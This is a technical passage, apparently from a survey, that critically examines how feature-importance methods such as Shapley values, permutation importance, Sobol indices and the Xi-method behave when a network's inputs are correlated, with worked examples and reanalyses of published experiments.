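| Interaction | 1 − 4ρ² | −1.56 |

The interaction's covariance is negative when the correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5, but this is no reason to leave the interaction out, since an extra term can be given zero weight and so cannot make the best possible fit worse. Enouen and Liu explain that the covariance can be negative because it reflects both the information the inputs provide only in combination and the information each already provides about the other. Adding X₂ and the interaction to a model that has X₁ explains a further 3ρ² + 1 − 4ρ² = 1 − ρ² of variance, which is never negative. Enouen and Liu know of no counterpart to the Sobol' index that predicts how much an arbitrary term would help when inputs are correlated. The effect can instead be measured directly by fitting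 the model with and without the term and comparing the errors.

With only two inputs, the interaction term under Hooker's rule is orthogonal to every function of either input alone, so its variance is the error that a model without interactions cannot avoid. For this function, that variance is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²). It makes up 50% of the output variance at zero correlation (1 out of 2), but only 3% at a correlation of 0.8 (0.08 out of 2.64). When X₁ and X₂ are nearly equal, their product is close to the average of their squares, which requires no interaction. The interaction term can therefore be small because the network combines its inputs only weakly or because the inputs rarely differ much in the data.

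### Evidence from neural networks

Ferrere and colleagues applied the categorical method to four trained networks. One is a small network that ranks nursery-school applications. Its data contain every combination of values of the eight inputs once, so the inputs are independent, and Shapley values calculated from the decomposition should match those from KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method. The researchers report that they match, but for one input and class the mean squared difference was 0.044. This corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.2, which is large if the outputs are probabilities. Even a close match would not show that the method works for dependent inputs, because the inputs here are independent.

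For the other three networks, the main check was how much of the variance in predictions the terms reproduced:

| Network | Inputs | Single-input terms only | With 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer classifying poker hands | 10 | 0.3% | |
| Deep network predicting winners of the game Dota 2 | 113 | 36% | |
| Network recognising black-and-white digits | 784 | 54% | 86% |

For the digits, the output was the probability of a 3. The single-input terms took 10 seconds to compute, and the larger set took 15 minutes. The fit was measured on the same rows used for fitting, so adding functions cannot lower it. A good fit also doesn't show that the right input got the credit, because either of two duplicate columns reproduces the predictions equally well.

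In the poker test, the method used 5,000 functions and rated card ranks about ten times as important as suits. This fits the rules of the game, and the network was 98% accurate. But cards in a hand are nearly independent, so the test involves little of the correlation the method was designed to handle. For an image of an 8, the method attributed a lower probability of a 3 to the pixels that close the loops on the left. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't check it by changing those pixels and rerunning the network.

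Enouen and Liu trained additive models on the same data as ordinary networks, rather than decomposing the networks by Hooker's rule. In predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, a standard network was 80.4% accurate, an additive model with only single-input terms was 72.4% accurate, and one with interactions among up to five inputs was 82.2% accurate. On photographs of 200 bird species, a 50-layer ResNet was 65.0% accurate, a model that adds up separate image patches was 33.2% accurate, and one that combines patches in three-by-three blocks was 46.8% accurate.

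Enouen and Liu take a large gap as a sign that Shapley values oversimplify the network, and a small gap as a sign that one can generally trust them. The bird results do suggest that interactions matter for accuracy, although they accept that a better additive design might narrow the gap. The inference from a small gap is weaker, because equally accurate models can use different inputs. The function 2X₁ + X₂ is another counterexample. An additive model can reproduce it perfectly, but when the inputs are correlated, the Shapley values that Enouen and Liu study mix the effects of the two inputs. At a correlation of −0.8, the Shapley value for X₁ is 1.6X₁ + 0.8X₂ instead of 2X₁.

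## Breaking the correlations by resampling, and what a dataset alone cannot decide

The decompositions for dependent inputs keep the correlations in the data and account for them. Researchers more often remove the correlations by sampling each input independently and running the network on the new rows.

When inputs are sampled independently, a total index of zero again guarantees that the network does not use that input, at least on the sampled rows. But some of these rows combine values that never occur together. Training penalises a network only for errors on its training rows, so its predictions for other combinations depend partly on its architecture and random starting weights.

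### Three models that agree on every row

Suppose two columns of a table, X₁ and X₂, are identical and have a variance of 1. Consider three models:

f = X₁, g = X₂, h = 10X₁ − 9X₂

The functions f, g and h give the same prediction on every row. But raising X₁ by 1 while holding X₂ fixed raises f by 1, leaves g unchanged and raises h by 10.

Any measure that uses only the inputs and predictions in the table must score the three models alike, because it works from the same numbers each time. This applies to Sobol' indices estimated from the table, to Shapley effects, and to every measure that compares output distributions. Only new rows, in which X₁ and X₂ differ, can separate the models:

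| Scores of X₁ and X₂ | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order indices, from the table | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Total indices, from the table | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley effects, from the table | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total indices, independent sampling | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.55, 0.45 |

For h, independent sampling gives an output variance of 100 + 81 = 181, and X₁ accounts for 100 of it, or about 55%. Shares alone don't show how sensitive h is. Its variance is 181 times that of f, so it helps to report the variances too.

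More rows of the same kind would not help. Neither would the true labels, because they have the same relation to all three sets of predictions. Removing a column and training a new model doesn't help either, because the new model is the same whichever of the three models the analyst started with.

Training a linear model aX₁ + bX₂ shows how such differences can arise. Because the columns are identical, each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount. Training therefore determines a + b but leaves a − b at its random starting value. A penalty on large weights would pull the model towards equal weights, but that effect comes from the penalty, not the data.

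### When the correlation is strong but not perfect

If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.99, the three models no longer agree exactly. Suppose the label is X₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. The average squared error is 1 for f, 1.02 for g and 2.62 for h. Accuracy is now a strong reason to reject h, but only a very weak reason to prefer f to g.

Fisher and colleagues measure this ambiguity with *model class reliance*, the range of ratios of scrambled to original loss across a "Rashomon set" of nearly equally accurate models. With f as the reference and an allowed increase of 0.02 in average squared error, the set includes g, which has a ratio of 1 because scrambling X₁ does not affect it. The set also includes 2X₁ − X₂, which is as accurate as g but has a ratio of 8.8.

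Such a range describes the prediction problem, and a particular network could lie anywhere in it. To draw conclusions about COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that at least one accurate model in their class relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

An analyst can learn more from a model's predictions than from its accuracy, because the predictions contain no noise. If the analyst knows the model is linear, a few rows in which X₁ and X₂ differ are enough to work out its weights. But the function a network computes could have almost any shape, so the analyst needs rows throughout the region of interest.

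*Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) concerns people such as judges, whom researchers cannot query with invented cases. It gives a condition under which data can show whether an input matters. Shuffling must not create combinations that have zero probability in the data, as it would with two yes-or-no inputs that are never equal. Vebman proves that, under this condition, shuffling an input leaves the best predictor's squared error unchanged if and only if that input adds nothing to the average outcome once the others are known. The loan population meets the condition because both income groups live in both districts, so comparing applicants with the same income shows that the network ignores postcode.

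Some combinations of inputs are possible but may still be too rare in a finite table to be useful. For normal inputs with a correlation of 0.99, about 76% of rows made by drawing X₁ and X₂ independently have a larger gap between the two values than 99.7% of real rows do. The table contains almost no information about what a flexible network does when the gap is that large.

### What networks do away from the data

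Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how these unfamiliar rows affect permutation importance. They generated labels from a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, the sixth 0, and the last four between 0.5 and 1.5. Only X₁ and X₂ were correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. They trained random forests, linear models and neural networks with 20 hidden units on 2,000 rows at a time.

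With independent inputs, all three types of model ranked the inputs correctly. When X₁ and X₂ were correlated, the forests and networks ranked them above the three other inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. The linear models kept the right order, because a linear model's permutation importance depends only on each input's weight and variance. In a variant where X₁ and X₂ had weights of 0.8, larger samples reduced the error but didn't remove it. At high correlations, the average rank of X₁ and X₂, counted from the least important, should have been 4 but stayed at 5 or higher with up to 5,000 rows.

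In a simpler test, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data where the label was X₁ plus noise, and X₂ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with X₁. Predictions varied much more from one network to another away from the data than near it. Shuffling X₂ moves many rows away from the data, where arbitrary fluctuations in the predictions look like importance.

Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the formula that generated the labels. By that standard, a high score for X₂ is an error. But if a network's output changes with X₂ in the empty region, the network relies on X₂ there and the score describes it correctly, although this reliance may never affect a real case.

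Networks don't always extrapolate badly. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input test with different software in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Their networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, and the scores of X₁ and X₂ stayed close to what they are when the inputs are independent. Only the random forests gave inflated scores. How much the scores are distorted therefore seems to depend on the individual network and how it was trained.

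Even an accurate model can get misleading scores when shuffling breaks the correlations between inputs. The same team trained several models on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 inputs. A linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs was the most accurate on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, although the variance of house prices is only 84. With a shuffle that preserved the correlations, the error rose by 0.72. Shapley values had the same problem. For a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, the property tax rate received a value of 448, because the calculation included absurd predictions such as −1,000. The neural network was affected less, but its score for highway access was still about four times as high with the ordinary shuffle as with the one that preserved the correlations.

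### What a shuffle measures under correlation

Correlation also changes what permutation importance measures, even if the model extrapolates perfectly. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, derive the value that the score approaches in large samples. ("MDA", or mean decrease accuracy, is the usual name for permutation importance in random forests.) For squared error, the limit is the sum of three terms:

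1. *The total index on the original data*, multiplied by the variance.
2. *The marginal total index*, also multiplied by the variance. It is the same quantity after redrawing the input independently of the others.
3. *The shift in the average.* For given values of the other inputs, shuffling can change the average output. This term is the mean square of that change.

When f = X₁ and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.8, the three terms for X₁ are 0.36, 1 and 0.64, which sum to 2. With independent inputs they are 1, 1 and 0, which also sum to 2. All three terms for X₂ are zero in both cases. For any function without interactions, the sum is twice the second term, so the correlation does not affect the score.

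Interactions can make the third term dominate. Bénard and colleagues use a function that equals 1.5X₁X₂ when X₃ is positive and X₄X₅ when it is negative. All inputs are normal with a variance of 1. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, X₄ and X₅ have a correlation of 0.6, and the other pairs are independent. The table adds the total indices that independent sampling would give:

| Input | Total index, original data | Limit of permutation importance, halved | Total index, independent sampling |
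|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X₃ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| X₄ and X₅ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The first two columns of scores are shares of the label's variance, and the last is a share of the function's variance. About two-thirds of X₁'s permutation score comes from the third term. Bénard and colleagues conclude that permutation importance ranks these inputs wrongly. They are right if the aim is to find a small set of inputs that predicts well, because X₁ adds little once X₂ is known. But if the aim is to measure reliance, the total index on the original data is the misleading score, because independent sampling ranks the inputs in the same order as permutation.

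Extrapolation can also lower the scores. For forests trained on 3,000 rows of this example, the halved permutation score of X₁ averaged 0.24 instead of 0.64.

Their alternative, *Sobol-MDA*, estimates the total index on the original data without shuffling. It sends each row down the existing trees and follows both branches at every split on the input being scored. The prediction is the average label of the training rows that end up in the same set of leaves. The score is the rise in squared error divided by the variance of the label. In the example, the scores were 0.05 for X₁ and X₂, 0.45 for X₃, and 0.08 for X₄ and X₅.

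A second simulation had 200 inputs in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. The label depended on one input from each group. Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant inputs at the top in 90% of trials, while two versions of permutation importance did so in 0% and 33%. A method that retrains the forest with one input removed at a time never succeeded, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to noise from splitting the data several times. These results are for random forests, and the algorithm doesn't carry over directly to neural networks because they have no tree splits to skip.

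### Staying close to possible data

Independent sampling can produce records of people who finished school before they were born, or of patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Mase and colleagues argue that users cannot trust an explanation that depends on predictions for such cases. They also cite a 2020 attack in which an algorithm that treats real people unfairly appears fair because it behaves differently on synthetic rows.

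Independent sampling can miss a network's reliance on an input that affects every real prediction. Suppose X₁ and X₂ always match in real data, and the network returns X₁ when they nearly match and X₃ otherwise. Every real prediction then depends on X₁. But independent sampling rarely produces a near match, so sensitivity measures computed from those samples assign almost all the importance to X₃.

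Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each input to a bell-shaped scale according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict the input in question from the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors between rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original units.

They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the data if the converted inputs are jointly normal. For a perfect predictor, the score is then twice the total index on the original data, without the index's usual division by the variance. Like that index, the score is therefore zero for both of two identical columns.

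In the ten-input test, the restricted score of X₁ should be 0.033, compared with 0.167 if the inputs were independent. Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as the ground truth, and their networks came close to it. But X₁ has the same weight as X₃, and changing either by the same amount has the same effect on the prediction. The score of X₁ is lower only because X₁ varies little once X₂ is known. A large gap between free and restricted scores therefore does not prove extrapolation, although *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for biased importance scores, interprets such gaps as inflation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly criticizes permutation importance because an input's score need not vanish as its correlation with another input approaches 1. That is a fault if the score is meant to measure unique information, but a measure of reliance should behave this way.

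The model's predictions are a better sign of extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. When they shuffled the zoning column freely, the linear regression's predictions had a long tail of implausible house prices.

Mase and colleagues propose an alternative, *Cohort Shapley*, that uses only real rows. To explain one person's prediction, it starts with everyone in the data and, as each input is revealed, narrows the group to people who resemble that person on the inputs revealed so far. Each input gets credit for the change it makes in the group's average prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. For a lower-income applicant in South, the average rises from 0.2 for the whole loan population to 0.3 once both inputs are revealed. Postcode raises it by 0.06 if revealed first and by nothing if revealed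 second, so postcode gets 0.03 of the increase and income gets the remaining 0.07.

Cohort Shapley needs only predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS without access to the model. For the same reason, it cannot tell f, g and h apart. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that giving credit to unused variables is controversial, but they consider it desirable, especially for studying fairness.

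A compromise is to start from real rows and change an input only slightly. Borgonovo and colleagues test an index that divides the change in the prediction by the size of the step, squares the result and averages the squares. In the ten-input test, it gave X₁ and X₂ the same importance as the other inputs with a weight of 1, even at a correlation of 0.9. Small steps can also distinguish f, g and h. But, like gradients, they miss a threshold far from all the observed points.

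### Resampling the causes of the inputs

In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) assume that each input is a function of the inputs that cause it and its own noise term, and that these noise terms are independent. They resample the noise terms separately, instead of the inputs, which produces rows that follow the data's distribution. An analyst can then divide up the output variance without using impossible combinations of inputs.

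An input's *intrinsic causal contribution* is the variance that its own noise adds, leaving out what it inherits from its causes. Saha and colleagues compare this to a relay race, in which a runner who receives the baton late is responsible only for any further delay. In symbols, the contribution of input j, given a set I of noise terms that are already known, is

[Var(E[f | U_I, Uⱼ]) − Var(E[f | U_I])] / Var(f)

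where U stands for the noise terms. The result depends on the set I, so they average over either all orders or only those in which causes come before effects. If the inputs are independent, the contributions equal Shapley effects.

The method requires a causal graph with no cycles and no hidden common causes, and the choice of graph can change the answer. For example, a network might compute f = X₁ from inputs X₁ and X₂ that have a correlation of 0.8. If X₁ causes X₂, the method assigns a contribution of 1 to X₁ and 0 to X₂. If X₂ causes X₁, it assigns 0.36 to X₁ and 0.64 to X₂, although the network and the data are the same and the network never uses X₂.

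Saha and colleagues prove that, given the graph and some further assumptions, the joint distribution of the inputs and predictions determines the contributions. The contributions can therefore be estimated from data, but they cannot distinguish between models that make the same predictions. The assumptions rule out exact duplicates among the inputs, but not near-duplicates. If X₁ causes X₂ and their correlation is 0.99, X₁ has a contribution of 0.98 in the model g = X₂, almost the same as in f = X₁.

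They tested the method on small networks trained on synthetic data, car fuel consumption and COMPAS. They had no true scores to compare against, so they kept each method's top-ranked inputs, set the others to zero, and measured how much the predictions changed, counting a smaller change as better. All methods but one tied on the synthetic data. Intrinsic contributions beat the best alternative by about 7% and 6% on the other two datasets. The margins are small, and setting inputs to zero can create the unlikely rows that the method is meant to avoid.

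### Fidelity to the model or to the data

The case for independent sampling is that correlations may not last. Suppose X₁ is the income an applicant reports and X₂ is the same figure from a credit agency. The models f and g make identical predictions as long as both sources work. If the agency's feed fails, only g's predictions change. To find this out in advance, a bank has to test combinations of X₁ and X₂ that have not occurred yet.

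The case against shuffling is strongest when it creates combinations that could never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Predictions for pregnant men affect nobody, and two equally good networks may make different predictions for them.

Credit for unused inputs can also be useful to an auditor. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a linear model that predicts death within five years, and only the Shapley values that keep the correlations between inputs gave the index any credit. They note that such credit could reveal that a model implicitly depends on a sensitive attribute its designers excluded.

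Changing the model can also reduce the conflict. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse linear model with one whose penalty led it to spread weight across correlated genes. Scores that break the correlations then reflected the data better. A scientist who can choose which model to train has this option, but an auditor has to work with the network the bank already uses. The auditor can still limit extrapolation by resampling only the inputs that could realistically vary separately.

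## Comparing what labels depend on with what predictions depend on

A table that contains both true labels and a network's predictions allows two scores for each input. One measures the input's association with the label, and the other its association with the prediction. The *Xi-method*, from the 2023 paper on classifiers by Borgonovo and colleagues, compares them:

1. Score every input against the true labels. This step needs no model.
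2. Train a model and replace each label in the table with the model's prediction.
3. Score every input again on the same rows.
4. Compare the two lists, using the average difference between an input's two scores and the correlation between the two rankings.

The method never creates an unrealistic row. With images, it also doesn't require choosing a colour to mask pixels, a choice that can change the results of other methods. Borgonovo and colleagues interpret close agreement between the two lists as a sign that an accurate model's predictions reproduce the statistical dependence in the data. Treating the second list as a ranking of what the network uses goes further than that interpretation.

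They tried the method on three datasets, computing both lists on test data with ten cells per input. For their main score, the 1-norm measure, they add up the absolute differences between each class's overall probability and its probability within a cell, then average these sums over the cells. They prove that the score cannot exceed 2.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Mean difference between scores | Rank correlation |
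|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Random forest | 66% | 0.034 | 0.955 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet | 94% | 0.024 | 0.997 |
| Religious texts | Naive Bayes | 65% | 0.030 | 0.923 |

With squared differences or the Kuiper distance instead, the rank correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Only the clothing experiment involved a neural network.

### How accuracy forces the lists together

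If a classifier is accurate, the second list cannot be very different from the first, whatever inputs the classifier uses. This limit follows from the definition of the 1-norm measure, though Borgonovo and colleagues do not derive it. Let e be the share of rows where the prediction differs from the label, and eₖ the same share within cell k.

1. Each wrong prediction moves one row from one class to another. The overall class probabilities for labels and predictions therefore differ by at most 2e, adding up the absolute differences over classes.
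2. Within cell k, they differ by at most 2eₖ for the same reason.
3. The score compares the overall probabilities with those in the cell. Replacing labels with predictions moves the first by at most 2e and the second by at most 2eₖ, so the distance between them changes by at most 2e + 2eₖ.
4. Weighted by the size of the cells, the eₖ average to e. The average distance therefore changes by at most 4e:

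|score on labels − score on predictions| ≤ 4 × error rate

At 94% accuracy, the limit is 0.24, which is tight because the highest possible score with ten equally common classes is 1.8. The same limit applies to the Kuiper measure. If a network made no mistakes, its two lists would be identical, just as any two models with the same predictions must have identical lists.

Suppose someone trained a network on every second column of pixels and it was still 94% accurate. Each pixel in the missing columns would have a prediction score within 0.24 of its label score, even though the network never received that pixel. A missing pixel strongly associated with the labels would therefore score high on both lists.

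LeNet's mean difference of 0.024 is a tenth of the limit, so accuracy alone does not explain the close agreement. The difference can be much closer to the limit if a network's errors depend on a pixel's brightness. For example, suppose half of the images show shirts, regardless of how bright a certain pixel is, but a network always predicts "shirt" for the 12% of images where that pixel is brightest. If it makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 94%, and the pixel scores 0 on the labels and 0.21 on the predictions. LeNet's small differences suggest that its errors rarely depend on a pixel's brightness in this way, but they do not show which pixels it uses.

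The limit applies to scores, not rankings. Two pixels with label scores of 0.50 and 0.51 can swap places after a tiny change, so 94% accuracy does not guarantee a rank correlation of 0.997. Part of that correlation arises because both lists use the same test images. With 1,000 images per cell, a pixel unrelated to the labels would score about 0.07 by chance, and because 94% of the predictions equal the labels, most of this chance variation appears in both lists.

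Borgonovo and colleagues note that the Xi-method also works for regression, and Ghidini (2023) develops that version in *The Xi Method*. Accuracy constrains the comparison there too. When the labels and the predictions are each averaged at every value of an input, the standard deviations of the two sets of averages can differ by at most the standard deviation of the prediction error. Suppose postcode accounts for 36% of the outcome's variance, and the prediction error's variance is 1% of the outcome's. The variance that postcode accounts for in the predictions must then be between 25% and 49% of the outcome's variance, whether or not the network uses postcode.

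### The clothing heatmaps

Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels, of which 10,000 are for testing. Borgonovo and colleagues drew the scores as heatmaps. The highest scores were around the object, not at the exact centre of the image.

Borgonovo and colleagues also scored the pixels for one class at a time by recoding the labels as, for example, "trousers" or "not trousers". The highest scores for trousers were in the space between the legs, and those for T-shirts were where a long sleeve would be. They present these maps as insights into the LeNet model, and say the "focus" for dresses and shirts is on the whole garment.

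But they also report that maps computed from the true labels, without using a network, look similar. The pixels between the legs in pictures of trousers are usually dark, and the same pixels are often bright in pictures of other garments. These pixels will therefore score high for the labels and for the predictions of any accurate classifier.

Accuracy constrains the maps for single classes even more. Each wrong prediction affects two classes, the true one and the predicted one. With ten classes and 6% errors, an average of 1.2% of the images are wrong for a given class. The limit therefore averages 0.048, compared with a highest possible score of 0.36 for a class that makes up a tenth of the images.

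Testing whether LeNet uses the space between trouser legs would require filling in that space in the pictures and running the network again, although the edited pictures may look unlike anything in the training data.

### Wine: agreement that accuracy does not explain

The wine data contain 4,898 wines with eleven chemical measurements and a quality grade. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a random forest on 60% of them. (They describe the test set as the other 40% but later give its size as 2,573, which is more than half of the wines.)

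At 66% accuracy, the limit is 1.36, which is uninformative because no input could score more than about 1.35 on the labels, given how often each grade occurs. The rank correlation of 0.955 is therefore a finding about this forest rather than a consequence of its accuracy. Although the forest misgrades a third of the wines, the eleven inputs rank in much the same order by their association with its predictions as by their association with the true grades. The scores varied little when the test data were resampled 2,500 times, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the main pattern.

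The wine experiment also included two measures that depend on the forest itself: permutation importance and *Split and Count*, which measures how often the trees split on an input. Their rank correlations with the two lists were lower:

| | Score on labels | Score on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.791 | 0.709 |
| Split and Count | 0.809 | 0.709 |

The prediction scores match these measures slightly worse than the label scores do. One would expect the opposite if the prediction scores captured how this particular forest works. This is weak evidence, because there are only eleven inputs and the gap nearly disappears with squared differences.

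All four measures rank alcohol first. They disagree most clearly about density, which is among the top three inputs on both lists and by Split and Count, but much lower by permutation importance. Alcohol is less dense than water, so stronger wines tend to have a lower density, and this may explain much of the association between density and quality. The forest splits on density, so it makes some use of it, but shuffling density reduces the forest's performance only slightly if the forest can get most of the same information from alcohol.

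Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can credit an unused input because it correlates with a used one. They suggest scoring each input given the values of the inputs it correlates with. For density, this would mean comparing wines with similar alcohol content, which leaves fewer wines in each cell.

### Texts: zero for every word

For the third experiment, Borgonovo and colleagues used passages from eight religious books, including the Upanishads, the Tao Te Ching and the Book of Proverbs. The task was to identify which book a passage came from, based on how often each of about 8,300 words appears in it. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, on 70% of the passages.

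The highest-scoring words for individual books are often plausible. "Tao" comes first for the Tao Te Ching, and "brahman" and "devas" are among the top ten for the Upanishads. As with the trousers, the labels alone could produce much of this list, because a word that appears mainly in one book is already associated with that book in the labeled data, whatever the classifier learns.

A mean difference of 0.030 is harder to interpret here than for the images. If a share q of passages contain a word and the cells record only whether it appears, its score cannot exceed 4q(1 − q). A word found in 1% of passages can therefore score at most 0.04, even if it identifies the book perfectly, so a difference of 0.030 would be large for rare words.

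Permutation importance was zero for every word. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest this is because there are so many words that shuffling one makes no significant difference, and because most words are absent from most passages, so shuffling a word's column leaves it almost unchanged. But the classifier must use some of the words, or it would give the same answer for every passage. The zeros show that no single word matters much to its overall performance.

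A naive Bayes classifier also stores a weight for each word and book, which determines how much one more occurrence of the word changes the evidence for that book. These weights directly record what the model relies on. Comparing them with the two lists would have tested whether the prediction scores reflect what the model uses, but Borgonovo and colleagues did not do this.

### When the lists disagree

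Borgonovo and colleagues write that if a model fits well but its two lists are far apart, it predicts well without picking up the statistical relationships in the data. They give no general rule for how large a difference is too large. When a classifier makes few errors, the limit allows only a small difference between the lists. When it makes more, the lists can differ for reasons unrelated to which inputs it uses.

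One common reason for the difference is that a classifier reports only the most likely class. In the loan population, the most accurate yes-or-no classifier predicts "no default" for everyone, because default is never the more likely outcome, even for lower earners. Income therefore scores 0 on these predictions but 0.2 on the labels, even if the classifier has learned the default rates perfectly.

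The distortion can also go the other way. If 40% of higher earners and 60% of lower earners defaulted, and the two groups were the same size, the best classifier would predict default for all lower earners and nobody else. Income would still score 0.2 on the labels but 1 on the predictions.

Averaging the predicted probabilities within each cell, instead of counting predicted classes, removes this distortion. For the original loan network, income then scores 0.2 on both lists and postcode scores 0.12 on both, even though the network does not use postcode.

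Rare classes cause a similar problem. The wine forest predicted quality 4 only 12 times in more than 2,500 wines, so no input could score above about 0.02 for that class on the predictions. About 3% of the wines are labeled quality 4, so an input could score up to 0.13 on the labels. A gap between the lists for quality 4 would mainly reflect how seldom the forest predicts that grade. Borgonovo and colleagues give the same explanation for the very low scores they found for grades 4 and 8.

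Once an analyst has ruled out such causes, a much higher score on the predictions than on the labels, as in the shirt example, means that the model's output follows the input more closely than the true classes do. This could point to a shortcut or a systematic error. But the model might be using a correlated input instead, so the analyst still has to change the input and rerun the model to check.

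If an input scores much lower on the predictions than on the labels, the model fails to reproduce an association in the data, but it may still use the input. In the savings example, the network uses the other person's money even though that input has no association with the prediction. If the bank's recorded labels had wrongly depended on this input, the input would score high on the labels and still score zero on the predictions.

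### Two networks trained in different ways

Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, used a modified version of the Xi-method to compare two LeNet networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One used an ordinary form of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. The other used *replicated* gradient descent, which trains several copies of the network at once (here, three) and pulls their weights towards the average until they merge. This method aims to find a solution that still works if the weights change slightly, because such solutions tend to do better on new data.

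After 60 passes through the training data, both networks classified every training image correctly. The ordinary network got 27.7% of the test images wrong and the replicated network 25.3%.

Hahn then scored each of the 3,072 input values, one for each pixel and colour, by its association with the network's loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The score was the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and there was no separate list for the labels. The rankings for the two networks had these correlations:

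| Images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 60,000 | 0.907 |
| Correctly classified | 0.891 |
| Horses | 0.294 |
| Misclassified | 0.152 |

For horses, the ordinary network's highest scores were near the bottom of the image, mainly in the green channel. The replicated network's heatmap also had high scores in the centre, where Hahn could make out the outline of a horse. Hahn concludes that the ordinary network had learned to focus on the ground instead of the animal, and that the method can reveal such biases.

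The low correlation for horses shows that the two networks assign different probabilities to the same images, since identical probabilities would give identical scores, but it cannot show that either network uses the ground. The loss may be lower in photographs taken on grass because these also tend to show the whole horse from the side, which is easier to recognise. Even a network that used only the horse's shape would then have a lower loss on images with green pixels at the bottom. Replacing the grass while keeping the horse would distinguish between the two explanations.

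Scoring the loss is also a problem because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance ignores the size of the losses. A pixel can score high by separating losses of 0.0001 from losses of 0.001, even though the predictions barely differ. Many of the losses were probably close to zero, since most of the images were training images that both networks classified correctly.

The result for misclassified images is weaker still. The networks made different numbers of mistakes, so the two heatmaps do not cover the same set of images. With roughly 550 images in each of five cells, chance alone would give a pixel a score of about 0.03. Hahn says these heatmaps look like random noise and mentions the small sample as a possible cause.

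Across all images, the ordinary network's scores lay between about 0.062 and 0.070, while the replicated network's ranged from about 0.02 to 0.06. Hahn takes the wider range to mean that the replicated network distinguishes more sharply between important and unimportant pixels. The ordinary network's scores could also be close together because its loss varies with something that nearly all pixels share, such as the photograph's overall brightness. Comparing two networks trained by the same method from different starting weights would help, because some of the differences may not come from the optimiser.

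Hahn also added replicated training to the earlier comparison of mean dimension across network designs, with 120 training passes for each network:

| Design | Test error, ordinary | Test error, replicated | Mean dimension, ordinary | Mean dimension, replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 29.5% | 26.7% | 2.97 | 2.56 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.6% | 19.2% | 7.91 | 8.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.2% | 17.2% | 5.55 | 7.24 |

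Replicated training reduced the test error for all three networks, but lowered the mean dimension for LeNet-5 and raised it for the other two. Repeating the LeNet-5 experiment changed the mean dimension by no more than about 0.1, so the random start probably does not explain the difference there. These figures come from running the networks on altered inputs, so they are better evidence than the heatmaps are that the two training methods produce different functions, though they do not identify the pixels responsible.

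### Locating a fault in the data or the model

In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) proposes calling a statistical explanation wrong only if its estimate fails to approach the quantity it is meant to estimate. Ghidini objects to the common practice of calling an explanation wrong if it highlights something people consider irrelevant, such as the background in a picture of a cat, because the network may work in an unexpected way that an explanation should be able to reveal. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the Xi-method's estimates converge as the data grow, so the method meets Ghidini's standard.

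The guarantee applies to the estimate of a quantity but doesn't ensure that the quantity suits the auditor's question. In the loan population, postcode's estimated score would converge to 0.12 when computed from predicted probabilities. That score is correct in Ghidini's sense, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the network uses postcode. Measures that alter an input and record the change in the model's output would suit this auditor better, and Ghidini's general definition of an explanation includes them too.

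In *Applied Stochastic Models in Business and Industry*, Giudici, Ghidini and Raffinetti propose the *Xi-Lorenz method* as an alternative to Shapley values that requires less computation. Like the Xi-method, it gives explanations both before and after a model is trained. They make a stronger claim for comparing data and model, arguing that assessing the inputs separately from the outputs can show whether a shortcoming comes from noisy, incomplete or biased data or from the model's internal mechanisms. They report that the method was effective on simulated and real data.

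Comparing the two can help locate a fault. If postcode is strongly associated with a bank's predictions but not with its records of loan defaults, the association probably did not come from the training data, provided that those data resemble the records being scored. If the association is equally strong in both, the model has reproduced a pattern already present in the records.

But the comparison cannot show whether that pattern is correct. Suppose staff in South recorded late payments as defaults and staff in North did not. Postcode would be associated with the recorded labels, and an accurate model would reproduce the association. The two lists would agree, just as they would if people in South really defaulted more often. The bank would have to check the records to find the error.

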